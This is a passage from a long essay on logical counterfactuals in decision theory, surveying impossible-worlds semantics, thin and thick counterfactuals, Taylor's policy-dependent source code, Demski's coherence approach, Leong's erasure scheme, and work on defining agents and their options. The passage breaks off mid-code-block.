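The usual alternative is to add impossible worlds. In 1997, the philosopher Daniel Nolan proposed evaluating counterpossibles at worlds where the impossible "if" part holds. He also proposed that every possible world is more similar to the actual world than any impossible one is. Ordinary counterfactuals then keep their usual truth values, because we can evaluate them using only possible worlds.

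This is an imperfect fit for FDT. Suppose an agent's program takes one box, and we ask what would have happened if its algorithm had taken two. In some possible worlds, the agent runs a different program that takes two boxes. By Nolan's condition, all of these worlds are nearer than any world where the original program takes two. An agent that is sure it would have kept its program has to ignore the nearer worlds, which Kocurek notes violates the condition.

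Huang and Wen add more structure. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, so "if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal" is a counterpossible. But we can suppose that gold has atomic number 50 without giving up logic. They therefore place worlds with such gold among the "logic-normal" worlds, where classical logic holds although some metaphysical necessities fail. Contradictions belong in separate "anti-logical" worlds, where the model assigns a truth value to every sentence individually, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

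A selection function selects the worlds that matter for each supposition, and a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all of them. If the supposition is metaphysically possible, the selected worlds must be too. If it is logically possible, logic must hold in all of them. If it is logically impossible, the basic system requires only that the supposition be true in the selected worlds. An extended system requires the function to select at least one world, so that the counterfactual isn't trivially true.

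If a program returns 1, we could treat the supposition that it returns 2 like the gold and keep classical logic. But the program's code, the rules for running it and the supposition can't all be true, so we would have to give up one of them, and the logic doesn't specify which. We could instead put the supposition among the anti-logical worlds and keep all three, but the selection function could then pick a world where taking both boxes pays five billion. Huang and Wen prove that their basic system is sound and complete, which means that its rules derive exactly what holds under every permitted selection function, but an agent needs to know which selection function to use.

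One could try to measure how similar worlds are. *A Logic of Stability* (2025) treats two possible worlds as more similar the later their histories diverge, though it doesn't require this measure. This makes sense when we ask what would have happened if somebody had caught an earlier train. But a mathematical function doesn't start returning a different output at a particular moment, so we can't say when the worlds diverge.

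Kocurek lists two other approaches. Some philosophers extend causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, which is close to the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Others, including Kocurek, treat a counterpossible as a shift in what our words mean. On this view, to find out what would follow if a contradiction were true, we look for interpretations of the words that make it true and see what else is true under those interpretations.

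Kocurek uses this to answer an objection from Wolfgang Schwarz, who worries that imaging on an impossibility may not give us probabilities at all. If we suppose "A and not A", then "A" and "not A" both seem to get probability 1, but the probability of "not A" should be one minus that of "A". Kocurek replies that the agent may be imagining a situation in which its word "not" works strangely, while the theorist who describes the agent still uses the classical "not". The probabilities obey the usual axioms when stated in the theorist's language.

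I think this answers the objection, but it leaves open which interpretation to use. Kocurek says there is a vast space of interpretations, context determines which are reasonable, and in a sense the problem lingers. He also suggests letting artificial agents learn which similarity orderings or graphs yield the most utility in typical situations. That might produce successful agents, but we would be choosing a theory of counterfactuals by how well the agents that use it do. We could compare those agents by plugging different programs into `world()`, without first deciding what any of them could have done.

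### Thin and thick counterfactuals

In *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, Nisan (2018) separates the part of the problem that is easy to formalize from the part that isn't. Suppose a coin has landed tails, but you haven't seen it. You guess heads and lose. If you had guessed tails, the coin would obviously still have landed tails, and you would have won.

We reached this answer by changing the guess and keeping the coin fixed. But we could also describe the situation by the guess and whether it matches the coin. In fact they didn't match. If we change the guess to tails and keep the mismatch fixed, the coin would have been heads, and you would have lost again.

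| | Guess | Coin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Heads | Tails | Lose |
| Change the guess, keep the coin | Tails | Tails | Win |
| Change the guess, keep the mismatch | Tails | Heads | Lose |

The last row is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. If all four combinations of guess and coin are equally likely, the guess is independent both of the coin and of whether the two match. Nisan calls any counterfactual that fits the probabilities in this way "thin". In the simplest case, we choose a way of rearranging the coin's outcomes for each guess. If neither guess swaps the outcomes, the coin stays fixed. If guessing heads swaps them and guessing tails doesn't, whether the guess matches the coin stays fixed.

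Before the flip, a guess of tails has an even chance of winning under either rule, so the choice of rule makes no difference. It matters when we ask what would have happened in the case that actually occurred.

A thick counterfactual includes a reason to prefer one of the thin ones. Pearl's causal counterfactuals are thick because the causal model specifies that the guess doesn't affect the coin. In 2018, Nisan wrote that nobody had yet formalized thick counterfactuals for logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of someone who knows the axioms but hasn't worked out everything that follows from them. The best available tool was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It gives the probability of each combination of statements, but that information wasn't enough to choose between the last two rows.

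More recent work doesn't obviously supply what was missing. Huang and Wen still leave the selection function open, and Kocurek leaves the choice of interpretation to context. Both tell us what a counterpossible could mean once someone has made that choice.

One commenter under Nisan's post suggested ordering statements by simplicity and keeping the simpler one fixed. The coin is simpler than the match between guess and coin, so this would give the sensible answer. But as the commenter acknowledged, the ordering is somewhat arbitrary. We could instead take the match as basic and define the coin by combining the guess with the match.

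We might instead ask for counterfactuals that obey the right general laws. *provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015) proposes testing logical counterfactuals against axioms that David Galles and Judea Pearl gave for causal ones. Under one axiom, if we set a variable to a value, it has that value. Under another, if setting one variable would give a second variable a certain value, then also setting the second to that value changes nothing else. A theory that failed these tests would be suspect. But both answers about the coin pass, because we can write one causal model in which the coin is basic and another in which the match is basic, and both obey the axioms.

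### How soon does the contradiction appear?

Some critics think that the search for a thick notion is hopeless because a world where a fixed computation returns something else is logically incoherent. We can reason about such a world only until we reach a contradiction, so there can't be a full account of what is true in it. If the agent program is the single line `return 1`, this doesn't take long:

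1. Suppose that `agent()` returns 2.
2. By its code, `agent()` returns 1, so 1 = 2.
3. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1.
4. Multiplying both sides by 1,000,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000.

We can multiply by other numbers to show that all payoffs are equal, so there is nothing left to compare. Some critics conclude that there is no fact about what the agent would have got, or that an agent that acted differently would have had different source code.

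Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break if it broke them to return a different output, and how that would affect other logical statements. They said it wasn't clear that these questions are meaningful, or that a satisfactory general method exists, but they were still optimistic that more research could make progress.

A paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, doesn't by itself block the four steps above, because they use only the program's code and some arithmetic, not the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. We would also have to weaken the arithmetic or the rules for equality, and then we would face Soares and Fallenstein's question about which laws to give up. All payoffs are equal if we give up too few, and we can no longer derive a payoff of 1,000 for taking both boxes if we give up too many.

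Another reply is that no real reasoner draws every consequence of what it supposes. Suppose `agent()` runs for a billion steps before it returns 1. A reasoner that stops after a thousand steps can show from the code of `world()` that returning 2 leads to a payoff of 1,000, and it may never discover that `agent()` can't return 2. This fits the idea that hypotheticals are notes on scratch paper. The incoherence argument shows that there is no complete and consistent world where the same code returns 2, but an agent doesn't need one just to compare payoffs.

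*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that this might explain why logical inductors often give intuitively correct answers when they run only briefly. If the supposition is closer to its consequence than to the axioms, a short search is likely to reach the consequence before it finds a refutation. Its author tries to turn this idea into a definition but gets stuck, and suspects that the supposition alone may not determine a unique answer.

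Garrabrant informally conjectured a link between proof length and logical counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this conjecture using the Gödelian agent described earlier. The system can prove that taking action 1 would yield 0, although intuitively it wouldn't. So stopping before we reach a contradiction doesn't guarantee a sensible payoff.

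If the answer depends on a limited search, two observers who agree about the program and the world might disagree about what the program would have received, just because one searched for longer. With enough time, the more patient observer finds the contradiction and has no useful answer. If we pick one limit for everyone, we need a reason for picking it, as Slepnev did for his "magic constant".

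We can avoid the contradiction by deleting some of what we know before we start reasoning. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) sketches an informal scheme for erasing information until more than one option is consistent with what remains. In Newcomb's problem, we can forget the code of `agent()` and remember only that it returns the same number at both call sites. We can then suppose without contradiction that it returns 2, which gives a payoff of 1,000.

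It is less clear what to forget when `other()` is a rewritten copy of `agent()`. Suppose both return 1, so both players cooperate. To suppose instead that `agent()` returns 2, we have to forget its code and its output. But we also know that `other()` returns 1 and that the two outputs are equal, and we can't keep both facts.

| What we remember | What we forget | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
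| The two outputs are equal | `other()` returns 1 | 1 |
| `other()` returns 1 | The two outputs are equal | 3 |

Each row is consistent, so we have to choose what to keep fixed, as we did with the coin. Everyone wants to keep the coin fixed and let the match vary, but people who favour cooperating with copies want to keep the match between the programs fixed and let the other player's output vary. They can point out that a short proof shows the two programs agree, whereas nothing makes a guess agree with a coin. A causal decision theorist can accept the proof and still insist on keeping the output of `other()` fixed.

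## What could take the place of such a theory?

If we reject worlds in which a fixed program returns a different output, we still have to explain what an agent does when it compares its options. Jessica Taylor, a decision theorist, illustrates the problem with a robot that learns its source code is a program called A, considers actions X and Y, and takes X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed up to the decision and finds that A returns X. But while it was deciding, the robot believed that it could take Y, and it wants to keep believing that it could have.

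If the robot could have taken Y, there seems to be a possible world where A returns Y, which is the kind of world we wanted to avoid. Taylor has proposed two responses. We can deny that there is any fact about what would have happened, or deny that the robot would still have been running A.

### Conditionals that expire

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes. While it is deciding, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can ask what each one would guarantee and choose the best. Slepnev's proof-searching agent works like this. It uses material conditionals, which stop being useful once the robot has simulated A and knows that it took X, because every conditional that begins "if I took Y" is then vacuously true.

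Taylor doesn't object to input counterfactuals, which anyone can check by running A. In a discussion with her, Demski suggested that a counterfactual is real if it can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. Input counterfactuals pass this test, but material conditionals don't.

A nonrealist has trouble judging anyone else's decisions. Suppose the robot takes X although Y looks better to us, and a faster computer has already worked out that A returns X. All conditionals about Y are trivial for that computer, so it can't use them to criticize the robot. Taylor sees this relativism as a serious drawback. One commenter thought it harmless because whoever knows more is closer to the truth, but in this example the computer knows more than we do and its conditionals about Y are less informative than ours.

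Taylor also worries about a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average, but once you see tails, paying just costs you $100. A nonrealist agent that considers only what follows from its action, given what it has already seen, will refuse to pay, although before the toss it would have wanted to commit to paying.

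Nonrealism also leaves the agent vulnerable to spurious proofs. It abandons the separability claim entirely because, under nonrealism, a rejected option has no payoff, whether or not we know the agent's code.

### A different act, a different program

Taylor came to prefer what she calls policy-dependent source code. A program can implement only one policy, so if the robot's policy had been to take Y after reading that its code is A, its code would not have been A. If it had been B, the robot would have read "B" and done what its policy prescribes for that observation, which might be X. A robot that asks "what if I had taken Y after learning that my code is A?" overlooks that it would have learned something else.

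This approach drops the assumption that what an agent sees depends only on its past actions. The robot reads its code before it acts, but what it reads depends on its whole policy. One commenter compared the source code to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Taylor agreed that learning "my code is A" is much like learning "a predictor expects me to do whatever A does".

*On Functional Decision Theory* similarly suggests that an agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act" instead of supposing that a mathematical function returns a different output. This is an ordinary contingent supposition, since there are possible agents who choose the act, even if they don't follow FDT. In Taylor's proposal, the agent should also expect to find different code when it looks.

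This approach also keeps the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem from misleading the agent. The agent may be able to prove that its program takes the 5, and hence that if this program takes the 10, it gets nothing. But when the agent considers taking the 10, it imagines having a different program, to which the proof doesn't apply. It can then conclude that taking the 10 yields 10, without needing the chicken rule.

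However, many programs take the 10, and Taylor admits that her proposal doesn't determine which one the agent would have had. A commenter suggested a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation, and Taylor accepted this minimal change as one version of her idea. Any replacement that takes the 10 will do in the simple five-and-ten problem, but the choice matters in Troll Bridge. If we make the agent cross by adding a special line to its code, the troll may count that as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge, while a program that crosses for a good reason earns 10.

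So policy-dependent source code preserves a weaker form of the separability claim. The payoff for Y doesn't depend on A, because A isn't running in the imagined world, but it may depend on what replaces A. In a fair problem, two replacements with the same policy get the same payoff if the rest of the world stays the same.

### The lucky exception

Demski doubts that the rest of the world would stay the same. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, so something must have been different before they wrote it. Taylor accepts this. The difference might go back to a random event, the initial conditions of the universe, the laws of physics, or which agent in the universe one is.

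Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. Going left always yields 10, going right yields 5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite having the same history. Demski points out that the most plausible world containing such a program may be very different from ours. Perhaps the five-and-ten problem is extremely rare there, and going right would probably yield 100. The agent then goes right because it expects 100, but it gets 5.

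He extends this to a family of "exception" selves. For each whole number N, the Nth self goes right if it has played at least N rounds and has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose the worlds that produce these selves vary a lot, and a tenth of them are much better than anything the real agent could achieve. By about N = 10, we should expect to find a self that lives in one of these better worlds. Whenever the real agent has gone right at most a tenth of the time, this self would go right, so the agent copies it. The agent therefore never learns to go left more than 90% of the time. If it goes right in a tenth of the rounds, it averages 9.5 instead of 10.

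Demski says he is being "fast and loose" about how such an agent would reason, and Taylor hadn't specified a decision procedure for him to test. But the example shows how an agent could choose an act because the act would be good news about the world the agent lives in.

Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require us to imagine something even stranger. Suppose the agent is a program that maximizes a utility function U, and going left obviously maximizes U. If the agent goes right, there are three possible explanations: going right maximizes U after all, the agent maximizes something else, or it isn't a maximizer. A logical counterfactual keeps the program fixed, so only the first explanation is possible. Taylor finds the other two much easier to imagine. An agent that plans to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to discover that its code isn't a pure maximizer's.

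This is a good reason to think it's more natural to suppose that the agent's code is different, but it doesn't answer Demski's worry. Even if a world with an imperfect maximizer is easier to imagine, the riches in that world are not a reason to go right in this one. Taylor granted that such worlds might be "weird in a problematic way", since the process that builds agents with odd exceptions may differ from the one that builds simple maximizers.

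Taylor compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion, a standard test for evidential decision theory (EDT), which scores an act by what the agent should expect after learning that it has performed it. In this test, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking is therefore evidence that a person will get cancer, but abstaining does not prevent it. Taylor expected policy-dependent source code to have much in common with EDT. Demski found her proposal more plausible after the exchange, but still expected it to fail because of his example.

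### Choices in linear logic

Taylor has also modelled such problems in linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof uses up. If a dollar buys either tea or coffee, we can derive "I have tea" or "I have coffee" from "I have a dollar", but not both from the same dollar. Similarly, an agent with one decision to make can choose any of its options, but only one.

She describes the result as a mathematical framework that contains, in some sense, choices, together with the belief that these choices match the output of a particular program. So the model has some features of free will and some of determinism. It also avoids spurious proofs, a secondary benefit that she discussed in an appendix.

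Chris Leong, who proposed the scheme for erasing information described earlier, was not very impressed by that benefit. He thought almost any system would avoid the five-and-ten problem unless it used the logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one, so he wanted a philosophical argument for this system in particular. Taylor answered that the problem is broader. An agent that follows EDT and is certain of taking the 5 can't assign a value to taking the 10, because it would have to divide by zero. CDT assigns one only by imagining a physically impossible event. Now imagine a demon that would destroy the universe if it found a violation of physics. The demon should make no difference, because no violation ever occurs. But a CDT agent that imagines a small violation whenever it considers another act would also have to imagine the end of the universe. Leong conceded that the problem was broader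 than he had realized.

On Taylor's description, the separability claim holds inside the model, because the model's rules can give the consequences of a choice without first working out what the program returns. But someone must still justify those rules as a description of the world. When the opponent is a rewritten copy of the agent, this includes deciding whether the copy's output varies with the agent's choice.

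### Forgetting what one will do

Leong applies his own erasure scheme to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to take one box when it sees the money. An agent that sees the million can therefore infer that it will take one box, so taking both would contradict what it knows.

We get a real decision problem if we forget what the agent will do and what it sees. Two kinds of agent are then possible. Agents that take one box see the million and get it, while agents that take both see an empty box and get 1,000. We can compare these agents without imagining that any of them acts against its own code.

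In the five-and-ten problem, we forget everything about the agent except that it takes the 5 with some probability *p*. Its average payoff is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets a proof-searching agent behave as though it had forgotten what it will do.

We can't always forget so freely. Suppose that after taking one transparent box, the agent can choose between a further 1,000 and 2,000, and after taking both, between nothing and 10 million. If we forget that it prefers more money, agents that take one box no longer get a single payoff, because some of them choose the 1,000. Leong therefore compares complete plans:

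| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| One box | 2,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Both boxes | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Both boxes | 10 million | 10,001,000 |

The best plan begins by taking both boxes, which we would have missed by considering the first choice alone.

Demski objected that an agent sometimes has to consider an option that it knows to be inconsistent. Suppose a perfect predictor only cooks you dinners that it expects you to eat, and it serves you one you dislike. You can infer that you will eat it. But you should be the kind of agent that refuses, because then the predictor would never have served it. Leong answered by asking how the agent's program responds to an input that represents the situation, even if the situation itself can't arise. This turns the question into an input counterfactual. Demski still thought that erasure left too much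 unspecified. A rule for what to forget would give us logical counterfactuals, but finding that rule might be as hard as the original problem.

Another of Leong's examples shows that what a person treats as fixed can depend on what they know. Two people each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that both will choose A after hearing a certain fact. She tells one of them "the other person will choose A" and the other "the other person will choose the same as you". Both statements are true and the game is the same, but the first person treats the other's choice as fixed, while the second expects it to change along with their own.

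Erasure therefore weakens the separability claim in a different way from Taylor's proposal. We can define each option's payoff without the agent's code, since the code is among the things we forget, but only relative to what we choose to remember. Leong later also became less committed to requiring consistency. He came to consider consistent counterfactuals an especially useful model of what counterfactuals are, but not a complete account.

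### Coherent beliefs about what would happen

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that we may have been wrong to look for a correct procedure. Probability theory requires our probabilities to be consistent, so the chances of rain and no rain tomorrow must add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how likely rain is. Perhaps a theory of counterfactuals should likewise allow many different beliefs and exclude only incoherent ones. One obvious requirement is that whatever would happen if you did B does happen when you do B.

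This requirement alone permits taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Demski thinks we need more. His example has $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to take one box or both. It can value its options in two ways:

| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the prediction fixed | $5 | $6 |
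| Let the prediction follow the act | $10 | $1 |
| What the agent gets if it does this | $10 | $1 |

*Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that an agent that uses the first row is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that it finds acceptable individually but that can only lose it money. With these figures, a bookmaker could offer a contract that pays whatever the agent wins if it takes both boxes and is void otherwise. Before deciding, the agent knows that it will win only $1 if it takes both, so it sells the contract for $2. While deciding, it thinks that taking both would yield $6, so it agrees to buy the contract back for $5 if it takes both. It then loses $3 on the two deals if it takes both boxes, and both deals are void if it takes one.

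Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, as in evidential decision theory. But the expected loss from a mismatch shrinks as the act becomes less probable, and it is zero for an act the agent is certain not to take. The argument is therefore weakest for the options that make counterfactuals puzzling.

EDT, however, refuses to cross in Troll Bridge. Demski's solution makes the counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in reality without deriving one from the other. Suppose the agent believes that crossing would yield 10, and would keep this belief even if it proved that crossing yields −10. In the hypothetical case where it has that proof, it still crosses for a good reason, so the troll doesn't blow up the bridge. The Löb argument then fails, so no such proof exists. The conditional expectation can therefore also be 10, and the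 two expectations differ only in the hypothetical case.

Demski hadn't yet found rules that achieve this. The agent should also be able to learn which row of the table is right, but the obvious scheme, which keeps bets on what would have happened open after the agent acts, prevents this. If the agent takes one box, gets $10 and holds the prediction fixed, it concludes that both boxes would have held $11. The market price for "what both boxes would have paid" then stays around $11, and whoever bet on $1 probably never gets the money back. If we refund bets on acts that don't occur, only bets on the actual act count, and the market favors the second row. But proofs affect ordinary refundable bets in a way that brings Troll Bridge back. Demski wanted a conditional bet that avoids this, which would depart sharply from the usual definition of conditional probability. He had introduced the problem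 of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", but later said in the comments that he should have put this more modestly.

On this account, the requirements of coherence can be stated without referring to an agent's code, but they don't determine a single correct value for a rejected option. Two agents can face the same problem, reject the same option, and rationally disagree about what it would have yielded. Demski therefore gives up the separability claim as a claim about the decision problem and replaces it with constraints on what an agent may believe. He thought this was close to Taylor's nonrealism, except that she also seemed to treat counterfactual reasoning as ordinary reasoning from an added assumption, which fails in Troll Bridge.

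### Do counterfactuals explain themselves?

Leong came to suspect that nobody can explain counterfactuals without using them. He rejects David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. Perhaps they are built into how we make sense of the world, in which case we can study them only from within that way of thinking. Or perhaps we adopted them because they are useful. But to show this, we have to use counterfactuals about both the circumstances we might have faced and how we would have fared in them with other ways of thinking.

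In 2022, he offered a $1,000 prize for work on this idea. Several people answered that Pearl's causal models already explain counterfactuals without circularity. One gave an example in which it rains half the time and a sprinkler runs only when it isn't raining. To find out whether the grass would have been wet if the sprinkler had been off, we run two versions of a small program with the same weather and switch the sprinkler off in one. We then keep only the runs where the sprinkler was on in the unaltered version. It didn't rain in any of these runs, so the grass is always dry in the altered version.

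The computer can do this without a concept of "would have". Leong replied that we still need one to understand what the program is for, since an intervention is something we could make or not make. Even calling the sprinkler a variable seems to imply that it could have been in another state. He also pointed out that the method doesn't specify what to change in Newcomb's problem. This second reply seems stronger, because someone might learn to use "would have" from examples like the sprinkler, but the examples won't settle whether a prediction should change along with an act.

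tailcalled (2022) won the prize with *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*. In the discussion of the prize, tailcalled argued that we make up counterfactuals, but that the causal structure we build them from is real. If we claimed that a ball that fell here would have floated if dropped a metre to the left, we would have to treat the regularity of everything we observe as an enormous coincidence. This argument explains why people's counterfactuals about falling balls tend to agree. It gives less guidance about two copies of a program, because the physical laws are the same whether we keep the other copy's output fixed or let it vary.

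Even if Leong is right, the separability claim could still be true, because a definition that leaves out the agent's code may take some notion of "would" for granted.

The circularity is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to avoid counterfactuals by comparing how well different programs do. Under tailcalled's post, Martín Soto responded to the claim that one program would outperform another in expectation by arguing that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. For example, whether a program that defects outperforms one that cooperates with its copy depends on whether we also replace the copy.

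## What would a general theory have to say about agents and their place in the world?

Before we can decide whether to replace the copy along with the agent, we have to know which part of the world is the agent and which part is a copy. So far, the programmer has usually told us by naming a function `agent()`. Here is a world program with less helpful names:

```python
def world():
    return f() + 2 * g()
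```

Suppose `f()` and `g()` both return 1, so `world()` returns 3. If `f` is the agent, it could have done better by returning 2, and better still by returning a million if that is one of its options. If it had returned 2, the payoff would have been 4, or 6 if `g()` would also have returned 2. If `g` is the agent, we have to ask what its options are and whether `f()` would change with its choice. A theory that doesn't use the agent's code therefore needs another way to determine what counts as an agent, what its options are, and what else varies with its choice.

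### Which part is the agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

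The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

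Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into experiments. A variable is a decision if the rule behind it adapts to changes elsewhere, but stops adapting once the variable no longer affects anything. The mouse's move passes this test, because moving the cheese would make no difference to a mouse whose moves had no effect. A variable is part of the agent's goal if the agent still adapts to changes in it after we remove its effects on everything else. The mouse's position fails this test, because the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that these experiments identify all the decisions and goals, and no others, if agents always respond optimally and a few other assumptions hold.

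This definition already uses counterfactuals about the agent, but the central one, what the mouse would do if the cheese were elsewhere, is harmless. It is an input counterfactual, and we can find the answer by moving the cheese. The definition also does not depend on how a system produces its responses, which favors the separability claim. Two programs that would respond alike in all circumstances are either both agents or both not, even if their code has nothing in common.

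The experiments involve setting the mouse's move by hand, which is Pearl's intervention on an act. The framework also lets us change the mouse's decision rule, but it doesn't determine which of the two interventions a deliberating agent should imagine.

The definition also excludes some programs we have been calling agents. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. We can say the same about a one-line program that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would return 2 however the payoffs worked, though its programmer might have written something else. Slepnev's proof-searching program qualifies by itself, provided it would have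 received the world program's new source code if that program had been different.

In a fair problem, we could find the value of an option by running any program that returns it. A one-line program is enough, even though it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. So the payoff of 1,000 for taking both boxes is easy to define, but we need something more to say that anyone made a mistake.

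*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes a variable a "mechanism", their term for things like the mouse's decision rule or the slipperiness of the ice. We can describe the mouse's situation with or without these variables. Their procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them, although both describe essentially the same causal model.

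*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on choices we make. We have to choose a boundary between the system and everything else, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its action, and standards for what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting.

The boundary between the agent and the world matters most here. Suppose somebody orders soup if a coin lands heads and salad if it lands tails. If the coin is outside the agent, the question of what she would have ordered on tails is an input counterfactual, and the answer is obviously salad. If the coin is part of the agent, the same question is about a different output on the same input. Moving the boundary therefore turns an easy question into a hard one, even though the physical situation is the same.

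*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this relativism because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The paper instead examines what each component of the system does and how the components interact. It distinguishes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency requires the highest.

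On this view, two systems that behave identically might differ in whether they are agents, so we would have to examine how they work before asking what either could have done. We might still be able to assign values to their options without the code, but we would need the code, or something close to it, to determine whether a theory that applies only to agents applies to them.

### What are its options?

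Even after we have found the agent, we need a list of things it could do. Soares and Fallenstein set this problem aside, but they gave an example of why it is hard. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best, was meant to find a circuit that oscillates. In a simulation it would have evolved one, but on real hardware it used the circuit tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A designer listing the possible solutions beforehand would probably not have included this one.

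Soares and Fallenstein also imagine an environment where an agent might overheat and some actions require more computation than others. Suppose two programs both return 2, one immediately and the other after a billion steps that burn out its processor. They have the same output but different payoffs, so the problem is unfair, even though nobody in it reads anyone's code. Every physical agent takes time and gives off heat while it decides, so strictly speaking few real problems are fair.

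We can usually ignore the heat an agent's computation produces. If we can't, we could replace the option "return 2" with "return 2 after a billion steps", but then our list of options would describe how the agent computes.

Philosophers have tried to define what people can do without describing how their minds work. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) discusses the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer defended. According to this analysis, you could have done something else if you would have done it had you tried or chosen to. A customer who bought tea could have bought coffee because she would have got coffee if she had asked for it. Determinism doesn't rule out this ability, even if she was never going to ask.

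List thinks this makes the ability too easy to have. Somebody with a deep obsession may be psychologically unable to try anything except one particular thing. It can still be true that they would succeed at something else if they tried, but most of us would deny that they can do it.

He also uses an argument adapted from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose you don't try to do X, and you can't do it unless you try. It follows that you can't do X. But it doesn't follow that you would fail if you tried, so "can do X" and "would do X if you tried" mean different things. For example, somebody who is asleep can't get up and lock the door, but she would easily manage it if she tried, because she would have to be awake to try.

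A related analysis, which identifies abilities with dispositions, has a similar problem. A pianist who is disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly may freeze at an audition. She still has the general disposition, but she can't play the sonata well at that moment.

The conditional analysis gives decision theorists a list of an agent's options without requiring them to know its code. If a computer can display any whole number from 0 to 100, a program running on it has 101 options. But a one-line program gets the same list as a program that compares payoffs. And for a deterministic program, the supposition "if it had chosen 2" contradicts its code, so we have explained one counterfactual about its output with another.

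### Possibility at the level of agents

List wants to say that acting otherwise is possible in a deterministic world, without adding an "if" condition. His solution uses two levels of description. The physical state specifies every detail of the world. The agential state describes the agent and its surroundings in terms from our best theory of human behaviour, such as beliefs, desires and visible objects. The physical state determines the agential state, but many physical states can correspond to the same agential state.

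| Physical state at noon | Agential state at noon | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | Thirsty and undecided | She buys tea |
| *s*₂ | Thirsty and undecided | She buys coffee |
| *s*₃ | Craving coffee | She buys coffee |

Each physical state in the table has only one possible future, so determinism holds. But somebody who is thirsty and undecided may be in either *s*₁ or *s*₂, so her agential state is compatible with both purchases. In List's terms, an act is agentially possible at a time if it occurs in some physically possible history whose agential states match the actual ones up to that time. Buying either drink is therefore agentially possible for her at noon, even if she is in *s*₁. List argues that the agential level is the right one for questions about what people can do, because psychology explains human behaviour much better than physics does.

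Gebharter (2019) disputes this in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*. He builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List must accept, and concludes that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agential level. *No Easy Compatibilism* reviews the approaches of List, Ned Markosian and Scott Sehon, and judges all three unsuccessful. These critics ask whether List's kind of possibility is enough for free will. A decision theorist could concede that it isn't and still use it to identify an agent's options.

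The list of options can be short, though. The agential state includes the agent's surroundings, which in Newcomb's problem seem to include a box with a million dollars in it. If the predictor is perfect, no physically possible history contains both a full box and an agent who then takes both boxes. So when the box is full, taking both is not agentially possible, and the agent has only one option. We can avoid this by leaving the contents of the closed box out of the agential state, perhaps because the agent can't see them. Both acts are then possible, and the box is full in every history where the agent takes only that box. But if the boxes are transparent, the agent can see the contents and again has only one option.

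We also need a description of the agent that leaves out enough detail. Psychology provides one for people. For a short program, the best theory of its behaviour may be its source code, and then only one output is possible. List's account works for programs only if we set the code aside and describe them more coarsely, much as Leong's does when he tells us to forget the code.

### What counts as the same computation?

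The third thing missing from the world program is a way of telling which other parts of the world depend on the agent's choice. FDT's answer is that they depend on a function, which is different from a program. A program is a text that tells a computer what to do. A function assigns an output to each input, and many programs can compute the same function:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
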